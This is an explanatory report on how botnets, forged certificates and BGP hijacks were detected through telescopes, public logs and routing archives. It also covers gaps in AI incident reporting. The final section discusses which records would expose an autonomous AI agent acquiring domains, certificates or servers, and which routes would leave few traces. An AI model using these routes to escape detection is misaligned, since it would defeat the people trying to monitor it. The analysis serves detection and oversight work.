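Researchers have tested this with controlled experiments, mostly on vulnerable servers rather than infected home computers. The best-known experiment followed the discovery in April 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. Three weeks later, Durumeric, Li and colleagues found many servers still vulnerable and randomly divided their operators into two groups, as described in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). They emailed the first group immediately and the second more than a week later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the second, which hadn't yet been emailed. The warning therefore raised the share by about 13 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly half.

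Heartbleed was front-page news, so those operators may have been unusually receptive to warnings. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested less famous problems: industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls that protected IPv4 but not IPv6, and machines that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. The study varied the warning's recipient (the contact listed for the network, the national CERT or the US government's CERT), its level of detail and its language. A control group received no warning.

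Detailed emails sent directly to the network's own contact worked best. Compared with the control group, an additional 11% of contacts took action. Most still did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only some of their machines, and reminders didn't help. This is a problem for a system that relies so much on national CERTs, because sending warnings through them seems to make the warnings less effective. CERTs may still be necessary when a network has no usable contact, or when the evidence is too sensitive to send to a stranger.

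The evidence on infected home computers is more discouraging. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national programmes in which internet providers warned infected customers and helped them clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues compared these countries with others, using Conficker sinkhole records from 2009 to 2014. In the typical country, the number of infections fell by about 0.9% a week after its peak, so it took almost a year and a half to halve. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected after six years. The researchers found no detectable benefit from the national programmes (p = 0.54).

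The study was not a randomised experiment, and with so few national programmes it could have missed a modest benefit. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because its author had lost control of it. Asghari and his co-authors think that would have been a mistake, because a harmless leftover infection was often a sign that a machine was open to something worse. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% when they compared the two lists day by day, which reduces the effect of changing addresses.

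### The channels in late 2026

Shadowserver relies on sponsors, grants and donations, although national CERTs around the world use its data. It nearly shut down in 2020 when Cisco, its main funder, withdrew its support. Other companies and foundations then provided funding, but no government has a duty to keep the service running.

In the United States, the legal basis for sharing is uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share indicators with each other or the government. An indicator is a trace, such as an address, a file's digital fingerprint or a stolen password, that lets two parties tell whether they are dealing with the same attacker. The law expired during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026) and has lapsed twice in all, according to Bureaucracy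 Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

A temporary measure keeps the protections in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035, as DiMolfetta reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The obstacle is Rand Paul, chair of the responsible Senate committee, who insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies can still share information when the law lapses, but their lawyers have more reason to object. Industry groups and federal officials have warned that sharing would fall, which is plausible but remains a prediction.

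The government's own capacity has also shrunk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which receives and distributes many of these warnings, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That September it also stopped funding a centre that had long passed warnings to state and local governments. The centre now has to charge for membership.

The European Union has moved towards compulsory reporting. Under NIS2, a directive that covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing, an organisation that suffers a significant incident must send its national CERT or regulator an early warning within 24 hours. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report a month later. From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that make software and connected devices to meet similar deadlines for reporting severe security incidents and any flaws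 in their products that attackers are exploiting. Neither law requires researchers to report an attack they notice in a telescope or sinkhole, even if the victim hasn't noticed it and so can't report it.

Nobody designed these channels for AI agents. Shadowserver's reports identify infected or vulnerable machines, and the duties under NIS2 depend mainly on how serious an incident is, whatever caused it. If an agent broke into a server, a CERT could accept the report but would handle it as an ordinary intrusion. The process wouldn't require anyone to identify the agent's model or who was running it.

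The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but developers can report only the incidents they know about. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, directs the state's emergency office to take reports of "critical safety incidents" from both developers and the public. Loss of control over an advanced model counts as one only if someone dies or is injured. A network operator who found an agent copying itself from server to server might therefore have nothing to report under that part of the definition if nobody was hurt.

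## Mirai and the attack on Dyn

Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras and home routers, appeared in August 2016. Its operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. On 21 October 2016 one of these attacks hit Dyn, a company that ran DNS servers for many well-known websites. Browsers had trouble looking up the addresses of sites such as Twitter, Netflix and PayPal, so many people couldn't open them even though nobody had attacked the sites themselves.

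Merit's telescope had recorded Mirai's probes since the botnet's first day, but probes alone don't show what a botnet is for. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) gave the fullest account by combining the telescope's records with five other kinds of evidence, which universities, internet companies and victims had collected separately.

### How Mirai spread

An infected device sent probes to random IPv4 addresses on two ports used by Telnet, an old remote-login service. It skipped about 340 million addresses on a built-in list, including some belonging to the US Department of Defense. When another device answered, the infected device tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62. Many contained factory settings, such as "admin" or "123456", that would work if the owner had never changed them.

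If a password worked, the bot sent it to a report server along with the device's address. A separate program, called the loader, then logged in, checked what kind of processor the device had and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new bot deleted its own file and disguised its name. It also shut down Telnet and any rival malware so that competitors couldn't take over the device. It then started scanning while it waited for commands. Restarting the device removed Mirai, but if the password stayed the same, the next probe could lead to reinfection. Mirai wasn't quite a worm, because the bots only found victims and the loader infected them.

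Mirai's probes could be identified by their sequence numbers. A computer opens a connection by sending a packet with a sequence number, normally a random 32-bit one, and the other machine's reply includes that number plus one. Mirai used the target's IP address instead of a random number, which let a bot recognise replies to its probes without keeping a list of those it had sent.

An ordinary packet has a 1 in 2³² chance of matching this pattern. Merit's telescope, which then had 4.7 million addresses, received about 370 billion packets in a little over seven months. About 86 of them should have matched by chance, but 116.2 billion did. Before Mirai appeared, only three addresses had sent probes with this pattern to the telescope.

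The outbreak began with a scan from a single address at an American hosting company, from 01:42 to 03:59 UTC on 1 August. The botnet emerged at 04:37, and within a minute 834 devices were scanning. It had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues give an early doubling time of about 75 minutes, but no single doubling time fits these figures, because the number of infected devices doubled about every two and a half minutes at first and then took most of a day to grow sixfold. The loader may have started with devices that the two-hour scan had already found, much as the Witty worm probably started with a prepared group of victims.

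Mirai scanned more slowly than the earlier worms. Most bots scanned at under 250 bytes a second, about one six-thousandth of Slammer's rate, because cheap cameras and routers have little computing power and often a poor connection. They were still easy to detect, because a bot sending five probes a second would hit Merit's telescope after about three minutes on average.

During September the botnet had between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November, more than a month after the Dyn attack, when a new version began breaking into routers through a port that internet providers use to manage them. By the end of February 2017 it had shrunk to about 100,000. To limit the effect of devices changing addresses, the researchers counted only addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour. Over the whole period the telescope recorded Mirai probes from 55.4 million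 addresses, more than 90 times the peak.

### What each source added

| Source | What it contributed | What it couldn't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Merit's telescope | When scanning began, how the botnet grew and which networks the bots were on | What the bots were for and who controlled them |
| Internet-wide scans by Censys | The types and makers of devices | Which devices had Mirai |
| Honeypots and captured programs | Passwords, names of control servers and changes in the code | How many devices ran each version |
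| DNS records | Which control servers belonged together and roughly how busy they were | What orders the servers sent |
| Programs posing as bots | The time, target and method of each attack | Whether an attack succeeded |
| Victims' logs | The addresses that sent attack traffic | Which botnet those addresses belonged to |

Matching the telescope's records with the Censys scans was difficult. A full scan often took more than a day, and by then a device could have a new address. Mirai also shut down some of the services that would have identified the device. The researchers therefore used a Censys record only if the address had sent Mirai probes within 20 minutes of being scanned. That left 1.8 million records, and they could identify the type or maker of the device in only 31.5% of them. Most of those devices were cameras, video recorders and routers.

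The researchers also collected 1,028 copies of Mirai from their own honeypots, from honeypots run by Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, and from VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files. The programs contained 67 domain names of control servers. The researchers used DNS records to find every address these names had pointed to, then every other name that had pointed to those addresses, and so on. They found 33 groups of servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, which suggests that several operators were running separate Mirai botnets. Some were rivals, as Mirai bots attacked 47 of the 484 control servers that Akamai monitored.

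To compare the sizes of these botnets, the researchers counted how often customers of one large American internet provider looked up each group's domain names. These counts are a rough guide at best, since over 40% of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam.

The DNS records also contained possible early warnings. Lookups for one group of servers began on 1 August, almost three months before that group's first known attack. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that careful monitoring of DNS could help prevent attacks. This may be optimistic, because in August nobody had a list of suspicious names to monitor. Some early lookups may also have been for harmless websites, since at least 17% of Mirai's domains had expired under previous owners before the operators registered them.

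Akamai learned what the operators were doing by running a program that imitated an infected camera and connected to the control servers. Between 27 September 2016 and the end of February 2017, the program received 64,000 attack commands, many of them repeats, which the researchers grouped into 15,194 attacks. The most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, which was attacked 616 times. News reports disagreed about whether these attacks had badly disrupted Liberia's internet, and it's impossible to tell from the commands, which show only what the operators ordered.

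### Linking the attacks to the botnet

On 21 September 2016 an attack of 623 gigabits a second hit the website of Brian Krebs, a cybercrime journalist. Akamai was protecting the site and kept a sample of 12,847 addresses that had taken part. Of these, 96.4% had also sent Mirai probes to the telescope.

Google took over the site's protection and recorded 158,839 addresses in another attack on 25 September. The researchers gave Google their list of Mirai addresses, and Google, without sharing its logs, reported that 96.4% of the addresses it had recorded were again on that list. Address reassignment may have raised the match somewhat, since a Mirai device could later receive an address that another machine had used in the attack, but this is unlikely to explain such a large overlap in both samples.

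The researchers attribute the attacks on OVH, a French hosting company, to the same botnet that attacked Krebs, but the evidence is weaker. The attacks on OVH began on 18 September and reached almost one terabit (1,000 gigabits) a second, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. The researchers had no list of attacking addresses from OVH to compare with the telescope's records, and Akamai hadn't yet started listening to the control servers.

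Between 11:07 and 16:55 UTC on 21 October, the operators of one Mirai botnet sent 23 commands to attack Dyn. Most of the attacks lasted about 25 seconds, but the last two were meant to run for one hour and five hours. The attacks were mainly floods of requests to open connections that the bots never completed, which use up a server's capacity. Of the 107,464 attacking addresses that Dyn recorded, 71% also appeared among the Mirai addresses from the telescope. Mirai was clearly involved, but other machines may have joined in, since the match was incomplete.

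Antonakakis and colleagues also inferred a motive from the commands. The Dyn servers under attack handled lookups for Sony's PlayStation Network, and the same botnet was attacking Xbox Live and other gaming services that day. They concluded that the attacker was probably after gaming companies and disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident. In December 2020, a person who had been a minor at the time of the attack pleaded guilty in the United States and admitted that the aim had been to take the PlayStation Network offline. The motive would have been hard to infer from Dyn's own logs, which covered only the attack on Dyn.

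### Early detection and late understanding

Mirai's scanning was detectable almost immediately. Its probes soon equaled all other Telnet scanning in volume, so a telescope operator could have noticed the increase without knowing the quirk in the sequence numbers. But many kinds of malware scan for Telnet, and the telescope couldn't record the passwords Mirai would have tried or the program its loader would have installed.

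The first public reports of Mirai appeared on 31 August, 30 days after the first probe. Its purpose became obvious about three weeks later, when it was used to attack OVH and Krebs. But people had been uploading copies of Mirai to VirusTotal since 7 August, and an analyst who took one apart could probably have worked out what the botnet was for well before those attacks.

Mirai's author published the source code on 30 September. The release made Mirai easier to count by helping researchers recognise its probes, but it also let other criminals build their own botnets. They added new passwords, new ways to break in and, briefly, a domain-generation algorithm like Conficker's. Attacks became harder to attribute because the quirk in the probes identified only the malware family, not the person running it. One of the new botnets attacked Dyn three weeks later.

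Internet providers seem to have done more than device owners to shrink the botnet. Camera owners are hard to warn because a camera has no screen and its maker usually doesn't know who bought it. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers lost service in November when Mirai tried to infect their routers, could send the routers an automatic update, and infections fell soon afterwards. Between 21 September and the end of February, bots fell by 98.5% on Telefónica Colombia's network, 90% on Vietnam's VNPT and 80% on Claro's. These three networks accounted for about 30% of the total decline. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators acted, though the researchers had no direct confirmation. A few companies could make a large difference because the botnet was unusually concentrated, with 44% of its devices on ten networks in September.

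Identifying the people behind Mirai took longer. On 18 January 2017 Krebs named Paras Jha as its suspected author, and in February police arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack. In December 2017, 16 months after the first probe, Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman pleaded guilty to creating and running the original botnet. By then other people had been using the code for more than a year.

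### Aisuru

In August 2024 XLab, the research arm of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, noticed a large attack on Steam and Perfect World, two services that were distributing the new game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The attack came from a botnet called Aisuru. According to APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025), the botnet stopped operating in September after XLab exposed it, but a new version appeared the next month.

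Aisuru infects routers, cameras and video recorders, as Mirai did, but it relies heavily on software flaws as well as weak settings. In April 2025 its operators reportedly broke into the server that distributed updates for Totolink, a router maker. Any Totolink router that updated itself could then install the malware, and the botnet soon gained more than 100,000 devices. XLab gave this account in *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025), relying partly on an anonymous informant. It couldn't verify everything the informant said, but its own records supported parts of it. For example, a domain that delivered the malware entered a public ranking of the world's most popular domains at number 672,588 only a month after it was created.

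XLab also joined the botnet as a fake bot, as Akamai had. In September 2025 it received the commands for an attack that reached 11.5 terabits a second. Other commands made infected devices relay internet traffic for paying customers, a business that later became central to Kimwolf.

Aisuru's attacks were far larger than Mirai's. In May 2025, Aisuru hit Krebs's site with 6.35 terabits a second, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), ten times the size of the 2016 attack on the site. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) reports a 29.7-terabit-a-second attack in October. The record was 31.4 terabits a second by the end of the year, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, or about 50 times the size of the 2016 attack.

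XLab and KrebsOnSecurity put the Aisuru botnet at around 300,000 devices, while Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimate 1 to 4 million. The estimates may differ partly because observers confused Aisuru with another botnet, Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) acknowledged that it and other experts had probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's early activity.

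### Kimwolf and home connections for rent

Kimwolf could infect devices that Mirai couldn't reach. A home router normally blocks incoming connections to the devices behind it. Kimwolf's operators got around this by using residential proxies, services that let customers send web traffic through other people's home connections. When a customer requests a web page, a device inside the home fetches it and passes it back. The proxy software often comes hidden in phone apps or preinstalled on cheap Android TV boxes, so a household may not know it is part of such a service.

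Proxy companies generally refuse requests for addresses on a household's own network. Kimwolf's operators avoided this check by requesting domain names whose DNS records pointed to those addresses. The request could then reach the proxy device itself or another device in the same home. Many of the TV boxes were shipped with a debugging feature turned on, which gave anyone on the network full control without a password. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* reports that Kimwolf found and infected vulnerable devices within minutes of their joining the proxy service.

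A network telescope would have missed this method of spreading, because the operators found their victims through a proxy company's list of connected devices.

The infected devices were conspicuous in DNS lookups, though. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* explains that when a partner sent XLab a sample of the malware on 24 October 2025, the malware's control domain was second in Cloudflare's public ranking of the most popular domains, and that it overtook Google a week later. The infected devices were constantly looking up the domain through Cloudflare's DNS servers, so Cloudflare was in a much better position than readers of the ranking to see which addresses the lookups came from.

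Synthient, a small security company founded by Benjamin Brundage, a 22-year-old student, worked out how Kimwolf was spreading. On 12 November its honeypots recorded a rise in requests for a domain that pointed back to whichever device received them. The requests came through IPIDEA, a Chinese company that runs one of the largest residential proxy services. On 1 December the honeypots captured the commands that installed Kimwolf. By then the botnet had been highly active for almost four months, since early August.

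Synthient estimated that Kimwolf had about 2 million devices, although it recorded around 12 million addresses a week. XLab estimated at least 1.8 million devices and noted that a count at any one moment would be too low because people in different time zones switch their TV boxes off at different hours.

The operators rented out the infected devices as proxies, charging $1,400 a month for unlimited traffic. Customers could use them for advertising fraud or to try stolen passwords on other websites, whose logs would then show a household's IP address. A proxy inside a company's network can be more dangerous, because a customer using it may be able to reach other machines there, according to Riley Kilmer of the proxy-tracking company Spur, who spoke to KrebsOnSecurity.

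### What the takedowns achieved

Shutting down Kimwolf's control servers had little lasting effect while the botnet could still spread through IPIDEA. After one such attempt in late 2025, Brundage watched it grow from almost nothing to 2 million devices in a couple of days. On 17 December he warned IPIDEA and ten other proxy companies about the flaw, and IPIDEA fixed it on 28 December. The fix and the publication of his findings on 2 January slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets soon copied its method, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

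On 19 March 2026 American authorities seized domains and servers used by the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports more than 3 million devices across the four botnets and over 300,000 attack commands. It lists some twenty companies and organisations that helped, including Akamai, Cloudflare, Google, Shadowserver, Synthient and XLab. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

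It is unclear how much the operation reduced attacks. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 130 attacks of more than one terabit a second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, immediately after the seizures. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare suggests may reflect the action against the four botnets. If so, the effect was delayed. The third-quarter total was also still almost twice that of the first. The fall may instead reflect a change in attackers' methods. Use of one technique, which tricks other people's servers into flooding the victim with replies, rose almost sevenfold in the second quarter and nearly disappeared in the third.

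Smaller attacks became more common. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks on networks in the third quarter, compared with 23.2 million in the first half of the year. In early September, *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) had described the opposite trend, with fewer but more intense attacks. The trend may depend on which months and whose customers are counted.

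Mirai's code is also still in use ten years after its release. In August 2026, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of attack traffic that it classified as Mirai, about a fifth of the network attack traffic it blocked that quarter. Also in August, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described a new botnet that uses Mirai's framework to turn routers and similar devices into proxies.

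## From DigiNotar to the 1.1.1.1 certificates: public records as detectors

Anyone could have noticed Kimwolf's control domain in a public ranking. Public records of certificates and routes hold traces of other attacks. In 2011, when someone used forged certificates to spy on people in Iran, no public record of certificates existed, and only a browser warning exposed the attack.

### DigiNotar

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority (CA) confirms with a digital signature that an encryption key belongs to a name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of CAs they trust, and any CA on the list can issue a certificate for any name. Someone who has a false certificate for google.com and can divert traffic can therefore pose as Google and collect visitors' passwords while the browser shows a normal secure connection.

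DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA). According to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, an intruder entered through DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the machines that sign certificates on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The CA's automatic check of issued certificates against its records wasn't working. When it was running again on 19 July, staff found false certificates, revoked those they knew of and hired a security firm. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the break-in.

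They had missed at least one certificate, which covered every Google site. The intruder had tampered with records on the signing servers, where the only trace of this certificate was a serial number in a deleted file. From 4 August someone used the certificate on a large scale against people in Iran. Fox-IT thinks the attacker most likely planted false answers in DNS servers, which then sent visitors to a fake Google site.

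DigiNotar held evidence of the attack throughout. A browser can check with the issuing CA whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar logged these requests. Its server received 654,313 requests about the Google certificate from 298,140 addresses, and 95% of them came from Iran. Each time, the server returned "good", which was then the prescribed response for an unknown serial number. On 28 July, staff found that an Iranian address was checking another false certificate, but they didn't discover the larger attack.

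On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran, using the name "Alibo", asked on a Google help forum about a warning from Chrome (Claburn, 2011, *Gmail Attack Highlights Web Insecurity*). The warning appeared because Google had built an extra check into Chrome for certificates on its own sites. A browser without this check would have accepted the certificate. Germany's government CERT alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. The company revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August, 50 days after the intruder created it. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt.

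Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, including ones for Facebook, Skype and the CIA, but couldn't rule out more because the intruder had controlled the servers that held the logs.

### Certificate transparency

Google had no way of knowing that DigiNotar had issued a certificate in its name. Certificate transparency was designed to fix this by putting certificates in public logs, where domain owners can watch for ones they didn't request. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe how a CA submits a certificate to a log and the log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the certificate. The website presents this timestamp to visitors' browsers along with the certificate. Chrome and Safari require at least two timestamps, according to the Certificate Transparency project's website.

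Each log is built as a Merkle tree so that its operator can't secretly delete an entry. The tree relies on a hash function, H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a log contains eight certificates. The operator hashes each of them to get L1 to L8, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value is left:

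P1 = H(L1, L2), P2 = H(L3, L4), P3 = H(L5, L6), P4 = H(L7, L8)

Q1 = H(P1, P2), Q2 = H(P3, P4)

R = H(Q1, Q2)

The operator signs and publishes R, the root of the tree. To prove that the log contains certificate 6, the operator supplies only L5, P4 and Q1. This is called an inclusion proof, and anyone with the certificate can check it:

1. Hash certificate 6 to get L6.
2. Combine L5 and L6 to get P3.
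3. Combine P3 and P4 to get Q2.
4. Combine Q1 and Q2, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two match, certificate 6 is in the log. The proof needs three hashes for a log of eight certificates and one more each time the log doubles, so a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose a monitor, a program that regularly checks the log, saved the root H(Q1, P3) when the log held six certificates. After the log has grown to eight, the operator supplies Q1, P3 and P4. The monitor uses them to calculate H(Q1, P3), which should match the old root, and H(Q1, H(P3, P4)), which should match the new one. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first six certificates, Q1 or P3 would have changed and at least one comparison would fail.

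An operator could still cheat by keeping two versions of a log, one for a victim and one for everyone else. Each version would pass these tests, and someone would discover the fraud only by comparing their roots. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The logs also don't prevent a CA from issuing a false certificate. If browsers had required logging in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to either publish the Google certificate in a log, where Google could have found it weeks earlier, or use a certificate that browsers would reject.

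### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at 1.1.1.1. Devices that make encrypted lookups there check a certificate for that address, so an attacker with a false one might be able to read or alter the lookups. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve such certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina revoked five within 33 minutes, but the other seven remained valid for nine days to more than three months.

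All twelve certificates were in public logs. The first public report appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, over 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for security researchers, but its staff misjudged both. The company began investigating on 3 September, after a post on a public mailing list. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS Privacy Risked by Unauthorized Certificates* attributes the post to the researcher Youfu Zhang.

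Within an hour and a half of the post, Cloudflare had used the logs to find nine of the certificates. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and by the next morning Fina had revoked all of them.

Cloudflare should have been well placed to notice earlier, because it operates certificate logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates for their domains. It gives three reasons why it didn't. Its alert system failed to handle certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't built filters good enough to separate suspicious certificates from the huge number issued legitimately for its own names. Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its domains. Anyone monitoring a public log therefore needs an accurate list of what should be there and few enough false alarms to be able to check the remaining alerts.

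Cloudflare also called the detection lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most DNS software doesn't, so Fina could have issued unlogged certificates that still worked for some devices.

The damage was probably small. Fina said it had created the certificates for internal tests and destroyed the private keys, though Cloudflare couldn't verify this. Microsoft's systems accepted Fina's certificates, but Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla didn't by default. An attacker would also have needed to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1, for example by announcing a false route (Unmitigated Risk, 2025). Cloudflare searched old BGP announcements and found no sign of one, but it had no reliable way to detect an attacker already between a user and its servers.

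### How a hijack looks in the BGP archives

RouteViews and RIPE's collectors depend on volunteer networks. Each network connects its router to a collector, sends a full copy of its routing table and then reports every change (*BEAR*, 2025). RouteViews now has more than 40 collectors, mostly at exchange points where many networks connect, and relies on research grants and donations (Paeps, *The RouteViews Project*, 2026). Its archives record the route withdrawals that follow when a government disconnects a country, as well as hijacks, in which a network announces addresses that belong to someone else.

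On 24 April 2018 a hijack diverted traffic meant for Amazon's DNS servers. Amazon was announcing several blocks of 512 addresses, such as 205.251.192.0/23. At 11:05:41 UTC, eNET, a small American hosting company, began announcing /24 blocks, which hold 256 addresses each, inside Amazon's. Routers prefer the route for the smallest block that contains an address, so any router that accepted eNET's announcements sent eNET the traffic for those addresses.

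In *What Happened?*, Siddiqui (2018) traced the announcements second by second. Isolario, another collector project, recorded the first one immediately, and RIPE's data contains one from a second later. The routes spread mostly through Hurricane Electric, a large network that passed them on to many others. The collectors began recording withdrawals at about 12:55.

Meanwhile, the attackers answered DNS lookups in Amazon's place. They sent people trying to reach the cryptocurrency site MyEtherWallet to a server in Russia and stole about $150,000, according to Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018). The fake site's certificate was bogus, so browsers should have displayed a warning.

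Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and cryptocurrencies* (2018) mentions that a dozen news stories about the theft appeared within a few hours. But when the network engineer Fredrik Korsbäck posted *The story about hijack* (2018) to a North American network operators' mailing list at 18:35 UTC, more than five hours after the routes had disappeared, he was surprised that nobody there had raised the attack. He reconstructed it from his own logs and a tool that replays BGP archives. Any other operator could have done the same while the attack was under way.

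Hijacks are hard to identify in real time because an unfamiliar route may be legitimate. A company under a DDoS attack, for example, might ask a protection service to announce some of its addresses. There is also a lot of data to search. *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security* (2026) collected 232 incidents that people had reported on thirteen mailing lists, 150 of them hijacks of address blocks. It matched each incident to the archives for twelve hours before and after, which produced 15.7 billion BGP messages, or about 68 million per incident. The collection leaves out any hijack that nobody reported.

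Address owners can make false routes easier to recognise by publishing signed records of which networks may announce their addresses. By March 2025 these records covered 57.1% of IPv4 blocks in the routing table, according to *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). However, estimates of how many networks check them range from several hundred to just over 3,000, out of about 77,600.

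Partial checking can even hide a hijack from its victims. Suppose network A sends its traffic through network B, which rejects a false route and doesn't pass it on to A. B then forwards A's packets to network C, which doesn't check routes and has accepted the false one. The packets go to the hijacker even though A's routing table looks correct. Chen and colleagues compared routing tables from over 370 vantage points and found 1,393 possible cases in two months of 2025, of which 318 remained after further checks. Some looked like careless configuration. The choice of vantage points strongly affected which cases were visible.

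Collectors receive routes from only a small share of all networks, which seriously limits the hijacks they can detect. The researcher Thomas Holterbach notes that this share has stayed low even as the collectors have expanded, because the internet has grown too. In the Amazon hijack, the company Dyn found that only about 15% of its monitoring points had received the false routes. Public collectors could easily all miss a smaller or more local hijack.

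### Passive DNS and who pays for it

Routing archives don't contain domain names, so an investigator who wants to know where a name pointed last month needs passive DNS. Florian Weimer invented the method in 2004, according to Edmonds's *ISC Passive DNS*. A sensor beside a recursive resolver copies the answers that arrive from other DNS servers and sends them to a central database, which stores each name, its address and the dates of the first and last sightings. The sensor misses lookups that the resolver answers from its cache, but one fresh answer is enough to create a record.

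The largest databases belong to companies. DomainTools' *DNSDB Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2022) describes one with over 100 billion records and more than 400 sensors, whose operators the company doesn't name. Customers need approval first because the records are sensitive, and they pay by the number of searches. Internet providers that contribute data can get discounts, and academics and volunteers can apply for cheap or free access.

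This database began at a non-profit, Internet Systems Consortium. Its founder, Paul Vixie, bought the database in 2013 for a new company and defended the sale in Farsight Security's *Farsight Long View* (2014). Collecting the data required three data centres, constant equipment upgrades and lawyers to draft contracts, and Vixie wrote that the work "wasn't sustainable" as a non-profit project. The non-profit had already charged commercial users. He also argued that selling the data to competitors was better for security than every company building a private collection, since an attacker would rather be seen by one company than by a whole industry.

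Vixie had an obvious interest in the argument, but the costs were real, and RouteViews still relies on grants, which suggests that they are hard to cover in other ways. Some public bodies run smaller collections. Austria's national CERT built one that deletes the sender's and recipient's addresses before storing an answer (Kaplan and Lendl, 2014, *Passive DNS @ AcoNet / CERT.at*).

### What these records could show of an AI agent

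DigiNotar's Google certificate, Fina's test certificates and eNET's routes were all detectable because the rightful owners knew they hadn't authorized them. Google hadn't asked DigiNotar for a certificate, and Amazon hadn't asked eNET to carry its traffic. This method would not catch an AI agent that registers its own domain, because the agent controls the domain, its certificate is genuine, and there is no other owner to notice a conflict.

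The agent would still leave dated traces if it registered a domain, obtained a certificate and rented a server. The new name would appear in the registry's master list even if nobody had looked it up, and DomainTools receives these lists for many domain endings. The certificate would appear in public logs. Once a device looked up the name through a resolver with a sensor, passive DNS would link the name to the server's address. The routing archives would probably contain nothing new, because a rented server normally uses addresses that the hosting company already announces.

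None of these records would show whether a person or a program had made the purchases. The records would also be hard to notice, because DomainTools alone collects over 200,000 DNS observations a second. An agent that registered hundreds of similar names at once might stand out, but spammers also register names this way.

The records would be much more useful to someone who already had a lead. If a victim found the agent's domain in its server logs, an investigator could look up when it was first used, which addresses it had pointed to and which other names had shared them. Antonakakis and colleagues used this method to group Mirai's control servers. The method works less well on shared hosting, where thousands of unrelated sites may have the same address.

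An agent may not need its own domain or certificate. It could work through accounts on existing websites, where some of its activity might appear in public edit logs, or host a page under a cloud company's domain and certificate. It could also run on a hacked server and only make outgoing connections. Even if it bought a domain and a server, the registrar and the hosting company would hold the most informative records, such as payment details and the addresses used to log in.

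## Iran's shutdowns and the networks that outsiders cannot see into

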